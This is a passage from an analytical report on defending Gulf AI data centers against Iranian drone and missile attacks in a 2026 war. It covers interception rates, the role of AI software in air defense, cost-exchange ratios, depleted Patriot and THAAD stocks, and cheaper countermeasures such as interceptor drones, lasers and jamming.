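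The arithmetic also holds only if the defender can shoot at every target. A layer with 40 interceptors ready to fire, using two per target, can engage 20 targets. If 100 drones arrive together, 80 pass unengaged. Even if the crew stops 90 percent of the other 20, two more get through, for a total of 82. The layer would stop 90 percent of a small raid but only 18 percent of this one. Crews can reload, but probably not before the raid is over.

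An attacker who knows this will try to make weapons arrive together, and will mix cheap drones with missiles so that the defender wastes shots. According to the Army's manual, a Patriot crew in a massed raid may fire once at a missile and save the planned second shot for a more important target. This saves interceptors but raises the chance that the missile gets through, from 9 percent to 30 percent in the earlier example.

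### What AI does at each step

Much of the automation in air defense is older than modern AI. Patriot had an automatic firing mode in the 2003 Iraq war. Newer software helps mostly with recognizing objects and combining large amounts of data, and its value varies considerably from step to step.

**Detecting and tracking.** If two sensors each have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drone and fail independently, at least one of them will detect it 96 percent of the time. Software has to recognize when two detections belong to the same drone and merge them into one track. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), built by Northrop Grumman, does this for radars and launchers that originally worked only within their own batteries. A Patriot radar covers only one sector of the sky, but a crew using IBCS can fire at a target that its own radar can't detect. The Congressional Research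 Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program* describes a Patriot battalion equipped with IBCS and a new radar. In a 2021 flight test, soldiers used IBCS to destroy a mock cruise missile despite jamming. The test showed that the network can work against one target, but not that it can handle a raid of 100. Most of what IBCS does is conventional tracking rather than AI.

Ukraine's Sky Fortress network uses thousands of microphones on poles. A Shahed drone's engine is loud, and software compares the sound with recordings of known drones. When several microphones pick up the same engine, the system can plot the drone's course and send it to gun crews on trucks. In 2024 General James Hecker, then commander of US air forces in Europe, said Ukraine had nearly 10,000 of these sensors and had used them against a raid of 84 drones, of which it shot down 80. That result depended on the whole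 defense, including the guns and crews, so we can't infer from it how many drones Ukraine would have stopped without the microphones.

**Identifying.** Birds and small drones look about the same size on radar, so classification software looks for other differences, such as the flicker of a propeller in the radar echo, a straight flight path or a shape in a camera image. Even a good classifier produces many false alarms if birds far outnumber drones. Suppose 1,000 birds and 10 drones pass a site in one night, and the software classifies 99 percent of each correctly. It will flag about 10 drones and 10 birds, so half the alarms are false. A second kind of sensor, such as a camera that checks each radar alarm, can remove most of the false ones.

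Predicting where an ordinary ballistic missile will land takes physics and little AI. Once its engine stops, the missile follows a curve that a computer can calculate from its speed, gravity and air resistance. Missiles that maneuver are harder to predict. Drones can turn at any moment, so software can only estimate which of several sites a drone is most likely to hit.

**Assigning weapons.** Engineers treat this as an optimization problem. In its simplest form, the computer tries to minimize the expected loss L:

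L = V₁(1 − p)^x₁ + V₂(1 − p)^x₂ + …

V is the value of whatever each weapon would hit, p is the chance that one interceptor succeeds, and x is the number of interceptors the computer assigns to that weapon. Say one drone is heading for a data center's main transformers, worth 10, and another for its parking lot, worth 1. The crew has two interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of success. Firing one at each drone leaves an expected loss of 3.3. Firing both at the first drone leaves 1.9, which is the better choice. Nobody can work this out by hand in a large raid. There are about 10^52 ways to assign 40 interceptors to 20 incoming weapons, too many even for software to check, so it searches for a good answer. Any answer depends on the values that people enter. If the host's air force hasn't told the system that a particular transformer yard powers a gigawatt of computing, the software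 will treat the yard as if it had little value.

An interceptor drone has to hit, or explode very near, a Shahed with a wingspan of about 2.5 meters. If it closes at 80 meters per second and its pilot's video arrives a fifth of a second late, the gap has shrunk by 16 meters by the time the pilot sees an image. Onboard image recognition removes this delay and keeps working if jamming cuts the radio link. Merops, an American interceptor drone that Ukraine has used against Shaheds, has this kind of guidance, according to its backers. Cicurel reports that the United States had sent 10,000 of them to the Middle East by late March. A maker's hit rate for such a drone is of little use unless the maker also reports how many launches never reached a target.

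**Assessing and learning.** After a raid, software can compare flights and look for patterns. *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026) describes a US Air Force project to do this for drone sightings across its bases. Base Operations, which makes the prototype and has an interest in selling it, says users want it immediately. The firm also says that troops on recent deployments logged sightings in a spreadsheet and turned them into a slide for their commander every day. According to the firm, one Air Force command sent its data away for two months of analysis and got back a report that was already out of date.

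Palantir's Maven Smart System helps at an earlier stage by combining satellite images, drone video and other intelligence so that analysts can find targets on the ground, including missile launchers. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60 percent of the time, while soldiers did so 84 percent of the time, and that Maven did much worse in snow. Speed was already the main reason to use it, and newer models are probably much more accurate.

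Speed is also the best argument for AI in the battery itself. If better tracking gives the crew an extra 30 seconds, they may be able to switch from salvos to shoot-look-shoot. In the earlier example, 40 interceptors would then be enough for about 30 targets instead of 20. That is a large gain for software, but 70 of the 100 drones would still not be fired on.

### How Gulf defenses performed in 2026

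By the end of the first phase of the war, the United States and its partners had stopped over 1,500 ballistic missiles and more than 6,000 drones heading for Israel, Arab states or American troops. Cooper (2026) gave these totals to the Senate on May 14 in *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region*. In June the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council said its member states alone had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026). The two counts overlap, so they can't be added.

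Calculating an interception rate also requires the number of weapons Iran launched. Cicurel estimates that Iran had launched about 1,560 ballistic missiles, 3,770 drones and 28 cruise missiles by late March, and that defenders intercepted over 90 percent of them. Rose, in *Air and Missile Defense in the Gulf*, gives a similar figure, based on preliminary assessments by the Pentagon and Gulf defense ministries. CSIS is more cautious, noting that some Gulf states reported rates of 80 to 90 percent, but that the United States hadn't independently verified these rates and they may include American interceptions. Fainberg and Fadlon give rates above 95 percent for the UAE up to the April ceasefire but warn that wartime censorship makes them hard to check. These estimates rely heavily on the same governments, which had reason to reassure the public, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement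 among independent sources would be.

The failure rate also depends on whether it counts every missile that defenses fail to destroy or only those that land in the country. In the first week, the UAE detected 205 ballistic missiles and destroyed 190, or 93 percent, according to The National (2026). Of the other 15, 13 fell into the sea and two landed in the country. Of 1,184 drones, 74 fell inside the UAE.

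Based on Cicurel's counts of more than 180 drone hits and more than 90 ballistic missile hits, about 5 percent of Iran's drones and 6 percent of its missiles hit something. Cicurel writes that drones evaded interception more often, but Iran launched more than twice as many of them. The missile figures include cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs over several miles and caused much of the damage in Israel. These bombs can't penetrate a hardened shelter, but they could do considerable damage to chillers and transformers in the open.

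American and Israeli strikes on launchers also helped the defenders, cutting Iran's ballistic missile fire from over 430 missiles on the first day to fewer than 30 a day in the second week. Iran spread its weapons over more than a dozen countries, which made it harder to saturate the defenses of any one of them. The defense behind the 90 percent rate therefore rarely faced the kind of concentrated raid that planners should fear most.

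Even so, the war badly damaged the sensors. Cicurel reports that Iran hit radars and communications equipment at seven US military sites, several of them more than once. The targets included a $1.1 billion early-warning radar at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar and a THAAD-type radar at an air base in Jordan. Iran also struck a radar base in the UAE. Some of these radars were probably vulnerable because they were built to watch the upper sky and don't reliably detect a low-flying Shahed. Losing a radar leaves crews with less warning and poorer tracks, so they may need more interceptors for each target. AI can combine data from the remaining sensors more efficiently, but it can't recover the data a destroyed radar would have collected.

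### What 90 percent means for one data center

The UAE's defense ministry said that by March 1 it had intercepted 506 of the 541 drones Iran had fired at the country, or almost 94 percent, according to Middle East Eye. Iran still hit two Amazon data centers that morning with drones from the remaining 35.

A national interception rate averages over hundreds of targets, but a data center's owner cares about only one. If each drone has a 10 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of n drones does is 1 − 0.9^n. The table gives this chance for several interception rates, assuming that the drones' chances are independent and that the defense doesn't run out of shots.

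| Drones aimed at the site | Chance at least one gets through, at 90% interception | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% | 39% |

A drone that gets through may hit a parking lot or an empty hall. If one in three of those that get through hits something vital, a raid of 20 drones against a defense that stops 90 percent of them has about an even chance of shutting down the data center. The attacker can also come back the next night. For a site that one drone can shut down, a 90 percent defense is enough to defeat a stray weapon or a token attack, but a determined attacker with a few dozen drones will probably succeed.

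The rate may also fall as a war goes on. In July an unnamed US official said that Iran had overwhelmed American systems with mixed attacks of drones and advanced ballistic missiles (Turse 2026, *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*). Iran had attacked at least nine US outposts since July 9, and several were significantly damaged. Interceptors were so scarce that American forces were letting some weapons through, though only where they judged that no American lives were at risk. Data centers need few people on site, and those people can take shelter, so under that rule a crew that was tracking a missile and had interceptors ready might still let it hit a data center.

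## Does defending a site cost more than attacking it?

Shooting down a weapon usually costs far more than building it. Korte (2026) reports in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes that a Shahed drone costs roughly $50,000 and a Patriot interceptor about $4 million. Analysts compare such prices using the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop one weapon divided by what that weapon cost the attacker. If one Patriot interceptor stops one Shahed, the ratio is 80 to 1.

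A defender can accept a ratio like that if the target is valuable enough, but a shortage of interceptors is a much harder problem because factories take years to make more.

### The ratio for each weapon

Cicurel estimates that a Shahed drone costs the attacker $50,000 to $70,000, and an Iranian ballistic missile from the low hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million. Some calculations instead use $35,000 for a drone, which CSIS's *Last Rounds?* gives as the price of LUCAS, an American copy of the Shahed. The defender's THAAD interceptors cost about $15 million each, according to the US budget figure in CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*.

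The table assumes the crew fires two interceptors at each target. The two ballistic missile prices are round numbers from the lower and upper parts of Cicurel's range.

| Attacking weapon | Two Patriot interceptors ($8 million) | Two THAAD interceptors ($30 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Drone at $35,000 | 230 to 1 | Can't intercept drones |
| Drone at $50,000 | 160 to 1 | Can't intercept drones |
| Ballistic missile at $300,000 | 27 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
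| Ballistic missile at $3 million | 2.7 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The highest cost ratios in the table are rare in practice because crews mostly leave drones to aircraft and short-range weapons, though CSIS notes that Gulf states may have fired Patriots at drones in the first days of the war. Some of the air-to-air missiles fighters use cost about $1 million each, still 20 times the price of a Shahed. Patriot's main job in the Gulf was to stop ballistic missiles, and there the ratio is lower but the defender has no cheaper option. Mark Cancian of CSIS and his colleague Park write in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that there are no good alternatives to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles, since the Navy ships that could help are generally too far away.

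The ratio also depends on how a crew fires. Shoot-look-shoot, which used 1.3 interceptors per target in the earlier example, would cut every figure in the table by about a third.

None of these figures includes the battery itself. Legis1 puts the cost of a THAAD battery with 192 interceptors at $2.73 billion, plus $32.5 million a year to run it. The upfront cost is about 9 percent of the $30 billion that Stargate UAE is expected to cost, and THAAD can't stop drones.

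### Why a crew might fire three interceptors at one drone

The cost-exchange ratio leaves out the value of the target. A crew that lets a $50,000 drone through doesn't lose $50,000. It loses whatever the drone hits. If money were the only consideration, an interceptor would be worth firing when

pD > c

An interceptor is worth firing if pD > c, where p is the chance that it prevents a hit, D is the damage the crew expects if nothing stops the weapon, and c is the interceptor's price. A $4 million Patriot interceptor with a 70 percent chance of success is worth firing if the expected damage is more than about $5.7 million.

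Suppose that one in three drones that get through causes $300 million of damage, or 1 percent of the value of a $30 billion campus, and the others cause none. The expected damage from each is then $100 million. If a $4 million interceptor has a 70 percent chance of stopping a drone, the first one fired prevents $70 million of damage on average. A second helps only if the first misses, so it prevents $21 million. A third prevents $6.3 million, still more than its price, but a fourth would prevent only $1.9 million. The campus's owner should therefore be willing to pay $12 million for three interceptors to stop one $50,000 drone, even though the cost-exchange ratio would be 240 to 1.

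Damage of $300 million is plausible. Cicurel cites a Pentagon assessment that one strike on the US Navy's Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain did about $200 million of damage. If the owners of an AI campus write off $30 billion over five years, each idle day costs them about $16 million, so an outage of just under three weeks would cost $300 million even if every chip survived.

A crew can use the same reasoning to decide when to hold fire. It isn't worth firing a Patriot at a drone heading for a parking lot, and it wasn't worth firing one to protect the little-used Amazon buildings that Iran hit in July, unless the owner could show that repairs would cost many millions.

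If the U.S. Army supplies the interceptors, American taxpayers pay for them, while most of the benefit goes to the host country and the companies that own the computers. The host could reimburse the United States, and the Gulf states can afford to. But even with that money, a factory with a backlog would need several years to deliver a new interceptor.

### What happens when the interceptors run out

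Suppose a defender has 800 Patriot interceptors and fires two at each incoming missile. The attacker has 600 missiles that cost $1 million each. Even if every pair of interceptors succeeds, the defender has none left after 400 missiles. The attacker has spent $400 million to use up $3.2 billion of interceptors, and it can fire the other 200 missiles at undefended targets. The defender can therefore lose even if each interceptor it fired prevented far more damage than it cost.

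When interceptors are scarce, the price in the formula is therefore too low. The true cost of firing one is the damage it could have prevented elsewhere or later. In the drone example, the second interceptor prevented $21 million of damage, well above its $4 million price. But if the crew could have saved it for a missile that would do $50 million of damage to an air base, it would have prevented $35 million there, and firing it at the drone would have been a mistake.

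The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* warns that a rival stronger than Iran might conclude from the war that it too can drain American munitions stocks. Draining them is a slow way to attack one data center, but an attacker already firing at bases, ports and oil fields does it at no extra cost.

### How many interceptors are left?

The Pentagon keeps the size of its missile stocks secret, so the best public figures are estimates by Cancian and Park. They start with the deliveries listed in Pentagon budget documents and assume a missile lasts 20 years. They then subtract 5 percent for training and testing, followed by transfers to Ukraine and the missiles fired in earlier conflicts. To estimate how many interceptors the Iran war used, they combine Pentagon statements with data from Gulf countries, the forces in the region and past firing habits. This estimate is the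 least certain step, because they have to judge how many of the interceptions were American.

| Date of estimate | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | About 2,330 | 360 (April estimate); 452 (July estimate) |
| Used by the April ceasefire | 1,060–1,430 | 190–290 |
| Left in late July | 759–827 | 234–278 |
| Left in November | About a third of the prewar stock | About half of the prewar stock |

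The April figures come from *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. The July figures, from Korte, imply that the United States had used about 65 percent of its Patriots in five months. The count excludes older PAC-2 missiles, of which the United States may have up to 400.

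The July report found 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors remaining, more than the 70 to 170 in the April figures for the ceasefire, even though there had been more fighting since. Most of the difference comes from the prewar figure, which CSIS raised from 360 to 452, probably because newer budget documents show deliveries that the older ones had scheduled for 2027. The July figure is the better one to use, but a revision of 25 percent shows how uncertain these estimates are. Army Times reported that the THAAD stock had fallen by 38 percent, which is the optimistic end of the July range of 38 to 48 percent.

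Three people familiar with Pentagon data told Winkie and Cohen of CNN that the CSIS estimates were close to the government's own. In September the Pentagon's inspector general confirmed a munitions shortfall, according to Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026), although Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, had said in July that the military had "everything it needs" for the campaign. The DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) put the cost of the munitions used by June 29 at $22.3 billion.

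Cancian and Park updated their estimates on November 10 in *Munition Inventories* (2026). They concluded that the United States had enough munitions to resume fighting Iran but expressed "great concern" about a war with China, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026).

The hosts' own stocks matter just as much to a data center in the Gulf, and some fell faster. Cicurel estimated in late March that Bahrain had possibly used 87 percent of its Patriot interceptors, the UAE and Kuwait roughly 75 percent each, and Qatar about 40 percent. Saudi Arabia had used only about 10 percent of its interceptors of all types. Cicurel warns that the true rates depend on how many interceptions American crews made and how accurate the prewar estimates were. The figures also exclude the July fighting and any later deliveries. But the two countries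 where Iran damaged Amazon's data centers were probably among those closest to running out.

### Why replacement takes years

In May, Cancian and Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* put production at about 650 of the newest Patriot interceptors and 96 THAAD interceptors a year. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that replenishing American Patriot stocks at 600 a year would take three years. That seems too optimistic, because about half of the Patriots go to other countries. If the United States receives 325 a year, replacing the 1,500 it has fired would take more than four and a half years. It actually received only 172 Patriots in fiscal year 2026, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap*.

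Lockheed Martin, which makes both interceptors, plans to raise its capacity to 2,000 Patriots and 400 THAADs a year. In July the Army awarded it a Patriot contract worth up to $58.6 billion that runs through fiscal year 2032. CSIS expects Patriot production to reach the new rate by 2030, while Cicurel expects both lines to reach their new rates in the early 2030s.

Even a fully funded order takes years to arrive, and Cancian and Park argue that the problem today is time rather than money. Officials need months to negotiate a contract, the first missile typically follows about three years later, and the rest of the order takes up to another year. Cancian told the BBC that the missiles arriving in 2026 came from money Congress approved in 2023. Deliveries from the Army's fiscal year 2027 request for 3,203 Patriots should begin in May 2029.

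THAAD stocks were expected to recover by the end of 2029, but that projection was made before the fighting resumed in the summer, so the date has probably slipped. The shortage began before the war. In December 2025, General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, warned that it would last into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*. Until the shortage ends, any data center that opens in the Gulf will have to compete for interceptors.

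### Who else needs the same interceptors?

The United States has eight THAAD batteries, which together hold 384 interceptors when fully loaded. The interceptors left in late July would fill only five of them, so sending one full battery to protect a data center would take about a fifth of the country's ready supply.

The Pentagon has already moved interceptors between regions. Legis1 reports that six THAAD launchers, the number in a full battery, went from South Korea to the Middle East in March and returned in June. The Pentagon also drew on weapons stored in Asia and Europe, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Even so, President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran in July because of a shortage of interceptors.

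Ukraine has perhaps the most urgent claim to Patriot interceptors. President Volodymyr Zelensky wrote to Trump that his country relies "almost exclusively" on the United States for defense against ballistic missiles. Axios reported that he wrote after a weekend in which Russia fired 30 of them. Firing two Patriots at each would take 60, more than Lockheed makes in a month. Al-Monitor reported in August that some European governments were keeping their own missiles in case they needed them.

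Taiwan is waiting for nearly $30 billion of American arms, including Patriots. Switzerland has threatened to buy a different system after learning that its Patriots might arrive late. The UAE is also in the queue, having ordered 96 THAAD interceptors in 2022, and Saudi Arabia is still waiting for part of its 2017 order of 360. A patron that puts itself first in line to defend an ally's data center may have to take missiles that another ally has already paid for.

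Analysts disagree about how much the shortage matters in Asia. The Heritage Foundation argues in *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* that China could put key American bases such as Andersen, on Guam, out of action within days at current stock levels. Brookings replies that a Chinese leader wouldn't risk a great-power war on the basis of weapons inventories alone, and that the United States still has plenty of anti-ship missiles and torpedoes. The Brookings argument is a good reason to doubt that China will attack soon, but military planners still have to prepare in case it does.

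A data center probably ranks fairly low among these claims. Before and during the war, American and Gulf forces put most of their Patriots around major bases and ports, according to Cicurel. Bases have troops to protect, and American crews were already putting lives first when interceptors ran short in July. Power and water plants should also come before a data center, since Gulf cities depend on desalinated water and the data center itself needs electricity.

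An oil refinery is a closer competitor for protection, because it too is expensive and has few people on site. Iran's attacks on Saudi Arabia rose from about six drones a day in the first ten days of the war to about 29 a day in the following week, most of them aimed at oil fields and export facilities. Unlike a refinery, a cloud company can often move its work to another country, as Amazon did, which weakens the case for protecting ordinary cloud sites. A large AI training cluster is harder to replace, so its owners could make a stronger claim to protection, particularly if its chips were scarce.

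A data center may still get some protection from a battery deployed to defend something else. For example, a Patriot battery defending Al Dhafra Air Base might also cover part of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. While the shortage lasts, sharing coverage is much easier to justify than giving a data center its own battery.

### Can strikes on launchers save interceptors?

Destroying a missile launcher before it fires can be much cheaper than intercepting its missiles. CSIS prices a bomb with a satellite guidance kit at less than $100,000. If the launcher would have fired five more missiles, defenders might have used ten Patriots, costing $40 million, to stop them. The bomb's price excludes the aircraft and its crew, but even a very expensive sortie could save money.

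The first weeks of the war support this argument. Israeli officials said Iran had about 300 missile launchers on March 3 and 160 on March 11. Iran's ballistic missile fire fell by the second week. At two interceptors per missile, that drop would have cut the number needed each day from about 860 to 60. This daily reduction of about 800 interceptors would be larger than a year's production of Patriots. CSIS gives the drop in Iranian fire as a main reason the United States had enough interceptors to keep fighting.

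Launcher losses may not explain the whole drop. Iran's drone launches also fell by 83 percent within a week, although drones are much harder to stop on the ground. A crew can launch a Shahed, which weighs about 200 kilograms, from a rail on a pickup truck and drive away. Iran may have been rationing its weapons, or the strikes may have disrupted its command. Its forces recovered enough to mount the mixed attacks on American bases in July.

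The strikes also used up scarce weapons. In the first 39 days, American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and about 1,100 JASSMs, air-launched cruise missiles that cost $2.6 million each. They fired these at many kinds of targets, so only part of the cost went toward hunting launchers. Once they had destroyed enough of Iran's air defenses, they could fly closer and use cheaper bombs.

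A defender also needs enough interceptors to survive the opening attacks, the Heritage Foundation points out, or it won't have time to find and destroy the launchers. And a patron can't bomb another country's launchers without going to war with it. In the Gulf that war was already under way, but Iran's first strikes on the Amazon data centers used drones, and bombing launchers does relatively little to stop drones.

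## Can interceptor drones, lasers and jamming lower the cost?

Cheap weapons can stop a Shahed drone for less than the drone costs, whereas the defender usually spends more than the attacker. None of them can stop a ballistic missile, so a data center in the Gulf would still depend on Patriot and THAAD for that.

### Interceptor drones

An interceptor drone chases an attacking drone and rams it or explodes beside it. Radar or microphones give the crew the target's rough position, a pilot or autopilot flies the interceptor there, and its camera finds the target at close range.

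Ukraine's best-known interceptor drone is the Sting, a bullet-shaped quadcopter built by Wild Hornets. Reuters' *Inside the Ukrainian interceptor drones wanted around the Gulf* (2026) puts its price at about $2,000, top speed at 280 kilometers per hour and maximum range at 37 kilometers. Someone who flies first-person-view drones can learn to use it in three or four days.

Wild Hornets says Stings destroyed more than 11,000 Russian drones between January and July, according to *Over 11,000 since start of year* (2026), an article by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET. That total includes Gerberas, which are often decoys. The company didn't say how many Stings missed, but its production figures allow a rough estimate. Wild Hornets makes over 10,000 Stings a month, and they hit more than 2,000 Russian drones in July. If crews used a full month's output, each hit took about five Stings and cost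 $10,000, still well below the price of a Shahed.

The US-backed Merops is a fixed-wing interceptor drone about a meter long. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Deploys Ukraine-Tested Merops Interceptor at Scale to Counter Iranian Shahed Drones* (2026) gives it a range of 5 to 20 kilometers and a 2-kilogram warhead, and crews can launch it from a pickup truck. The US Army bought 13,000 within about eight days of the start of the Iran war at roughly $15,000 each, so the order cost about as much as 49 Patriot interceptors.

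The combat record of Merops is harder to judge. C4ISRNET's *Video shows a Ukrainian unit running down a Russian Shahed* (2026) cites a production partner's claim that Merops has downed more than 4,000 Russian drones, and a US general's estimate in November 2025 that it accounted for 40 percent of all Shaheds destroyed in Ukraine. But Wild Hornets says the Sting has led its class every month since October 2025. If both were right, the Sting would also have destroyed more than 40 percent, leaving less than a fifth of the kills for all the guns, missiles and aircraft in Ukraine. There are no figures for the Middle East. Altman (2026) points out in *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds* that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress Merops had protected American troops, but didn't say how many Shaheds it had shot down.

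Speed is the main weakness of both models. A Sting gains only about 1.6 kilometers a minute on a propeller-driven Shahed, and its batteries last six minutes at top speed. It can't catch a jet-powered drone from behind, so it has to approach head-on and probably gets one chance. Wild Hornets has video of about 50 such interceptions and is testing a faster Sting that will cost about 30 percent more, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Wild Hornets develop new version of their interceptor drone*. Maneuvering targets are another problem, and the Romanian military blamed them for Merops's failure in a field test in April.

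### Guided rockets and guns

The Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System (APKWS) is a guidance kit for the 70-millimeter rockets that American aircraft have carried for decades. An aircraft or ground crew points a laser at the target, and the rocket steers toward the reflection. A complete round costs roughly $25,000 to $40,000 and has a range of about 5 kilometers when fired from the ground, or more when fired from an aircraft. American F-16s used it against Houthi drones over the Red Sea, and Ukraine fires it from trucks.

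An APKWS rocket is far cheaper than a million-dollar air-to-air missile, but the fighter that fires it costs tens of thousands of dollars an hour to fly. The laser that guides the rocket has to stay on the target until the rocket arrives, which limits how many drones a crew can engage at once, and thick dust or cloud can block the beam.

Guns fire the cheapest ammunition. Modern cannon shells can burst just ahead of a drone and scatter fragments in its path, at a cost of hundreds or a few thousand dollars per burst. Ukraine has shot down many Shaheds with the Gepard, a German vehicle from the 1970s whose two 35-millimeter cannons have a range of about 3.5 kilometers. A Middle Eastern defense contractor ordered $42 million worth of Slinger cannon systems and related equipment, according to C-UAS Hub's *EOS secures $45 million in counter-drone orders*.

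A Shahed crosses the last 2 kilometers to a gun in about 40 seconds, so several arriving together can overwhelm the gun. Russia also learned to fly Shaheds at altitudes of 2 to 3 kilometers, above the reach of the machine guns on Ukrainian pickup trucks.

### Jamming and false navigation signals

A Shahed uses inertial sensors to estimate its position from its own movements, and corrects the estimate with satellite navigation. A jammer drowns out the satellite signals, while a spoofer sends false ones that make the drone miscalculate its position and steer the wrong way. Both cost almost nothing to use once the equipment is in place.

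Jamming has to start early to do much good. A drone that loses satellite signals and has a constant error *a* in its measured acceleration drifts off course by about ½*at*² after *t* seconds. With an error of 0.01 meters per second squared, a drone jammed 3 kilometers from its target arrives a minute later and misses by only 18 meters. If jamming begins 20 kilometers away, the drone misses by more than 700 meters. That would save a single building, but on a campus 5 kilometers across the drone might hit another one.

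Ukraine has sent many Shaheds off course by spoofing satellite navigation signals. Russia responded with antennas that filter out signals from the ground. Some newer drones can also navigate by camera or receive commands by radio.

Other systems take over a drone through its radio link and land it. The American company Ondas has sold some to customers in the Middle East and elsewhere, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ondas receives USD6M in orders as demand and urgency grows*. These systems could stop a small commercial drone that a saboteur flies from outside the fence, but not a Shahed following a preset route, because it has no radio link to take over.

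### Lasers

A high-power laser holds its beam on one spot on a drone until the beam burns through the skin or ignites the fuel. Israel's Iron Beam has about 100 kilowatts of power and a claimed range of up to 10 kilometers. Israel said weaker lasers shot down dozens of Hezbollah drones in 2024, and its military received the first full Iron Beam in December 2025. Britain's DragonFire, which is about half as powerful as Iron Beam, has destroyed fast drones in trials, and the Royal Navy plans to install it on a destroyer by 2027. The British government says each DragonFire shot costs £10.

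The US Army sent 50-kilowatt lasers on armored vehicles to the Middle East in 2024. Its acquisition chief then told Congress that the heat, the electronics and the wear of constant driving made them hard to use on a vehicle. A laser at a data center would avoid some of these problems because it wouldn't have to move and would have plenty of power. Even if a 100-kilowatt laser draws 300 kilowatts while firing, that is 0.03 percent of a 1-gigawatt campus's supply.

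Time is the harder limit. Say a laser can engage drones within 3 kilometers, needs 5 seconds to burn through each one and takes 2 seconds to aim at the next. A Shahed crosses those 3 kilometers in about a minute, so if 20 arrive together, the laser can stop eight and the other 12 get past. A jet-powered drone flying at 500 kilometers per hour is in range for only 22 seconds, enough time to stop three.

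Dust and haze make this worse by scattering and absorbing the beam. A standard approximation for the share of light that gets through is e^(−3.9*d*/*V*), where *d* is the distance to the target and *V* is the visibility. The table assumes that the 5-second burn time applies when visibility is 20 kilometers.

| Visibility | Share of the beam that reaches a drone 3 km away | Time to burn through | Drones stopped in one minute |
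|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km (clear) | 56% | 5 seconds | 8 |
| 10 km (light haze) | 31% | 9 seconds | 5 |
| 5 km (dusty) | 10% | 29 seconds | 1 |

A real laser would do somewhat better, since the beam loses less power as the drone gets closer. But dust regularly cuts visibility in the Gulf to 5 kilometers or less, and an attacker could use weather forecasts to time a strike for those conditions. In humid air, water vapor also absorbs some of the beam and warms the air along its path, which spreads the beam out like a weak lens.

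The £10 price also leaves out the laser itself. If a laser cost $30 million and shot down 100 drones in its lifetime, each interception would cost $300,000. It would need to shoot down 2,000 drones to match the $15,000 price of a Merops.

### Microwave weapons

A high-power microwave weapon disrupts or burns out a drone's electronics with a burst of radio energy. Its beam is much wider than a laser's, so it can hit many drones at once. In a 2025 demonstration, the American company Epirus used its Leonidas system to disable 49 small drones with one pulse. Britain says its own microwave weapon costs about 10 pence a shot and has a range of up to a kilometer.

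These weapons have a short range because doubling the distance cuts the energy that reaches each drone to a quarter. Metal shielding around the drone's electronics shortens the range further. No government has published a combat record for these weapons against Shaheds. Near a data center, a crew would also have to keep the beam away from the controllers on the outdoor chillers and transformers.

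### Which part of the cost problem do they solve?

| Weapon | Propeller drone | Jet-powered drone | Cruise missile | Ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone | Yes | Head-on, or with a faster model | Very unlikely | No |
| APKWS | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Gun | Yes, at short range | Yes, with less time | Sometimes | No |
| Jamming or spoofing | Often | Often | Rarely | No |
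| Laser | Yes, in clear air | A few at a time | Unproven | No |
| Microwave | At very short range | At very short range | Unproven | No |

A ballistic warhead may fall its last 20 kilometers in ten seconds, and a Sting interceptor drone flies less than 800 meters in that time. A laser might burn through an attacking drone in ten seconds, but engineers build a warhead's nose to survive the heat of reentry.

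Cicurel estimates that Iran had launched about 3,770 drones and 1,560 ballistic missiles by late March. Firing two Patriots at every drone would have cost $30 billion and used more than three times the entire prewar American stock, while firing two Merops at each would have cost $113 million. Two Patriots for each ballistic missile would still have cost about $12.5 billion. Cheap interceptors can therefore remove most of the cost of stopping drones, but ballistic missiles then account for almost all of the remaining cost.

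The greater benefit of interceptor drones, lasers and jamming is that they leave more Patriots for ballistic missiles. The Gulf monarchies fired roughly 800 Patriots in the first three days of the war, according to the Moshe Dayan Center's *Exporting Combat Experience* (2026), and Ukrainian advisers criticized the "thoughtless" use of them against Shahed drones. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes low-cost interceptors as a complement to Patriot, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Powerus Opens UAE Facility to Build Guardian Interceptors Locally*.

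### Defending a campus of several square kilometers

The original Abu Dhabi campus would have a perimeter of about 20 kilometers. A defender could place ten guns with a 2-kilometer range along the fence, one every 2 kilometers. A Shahed would then come under fire at least 1.7 kilometers from the fence, about 35 seconds before reaching it. But a raid from one direction would face only two or three of the guns, so grouping them around the main substation and the chillers would probably make more sense.

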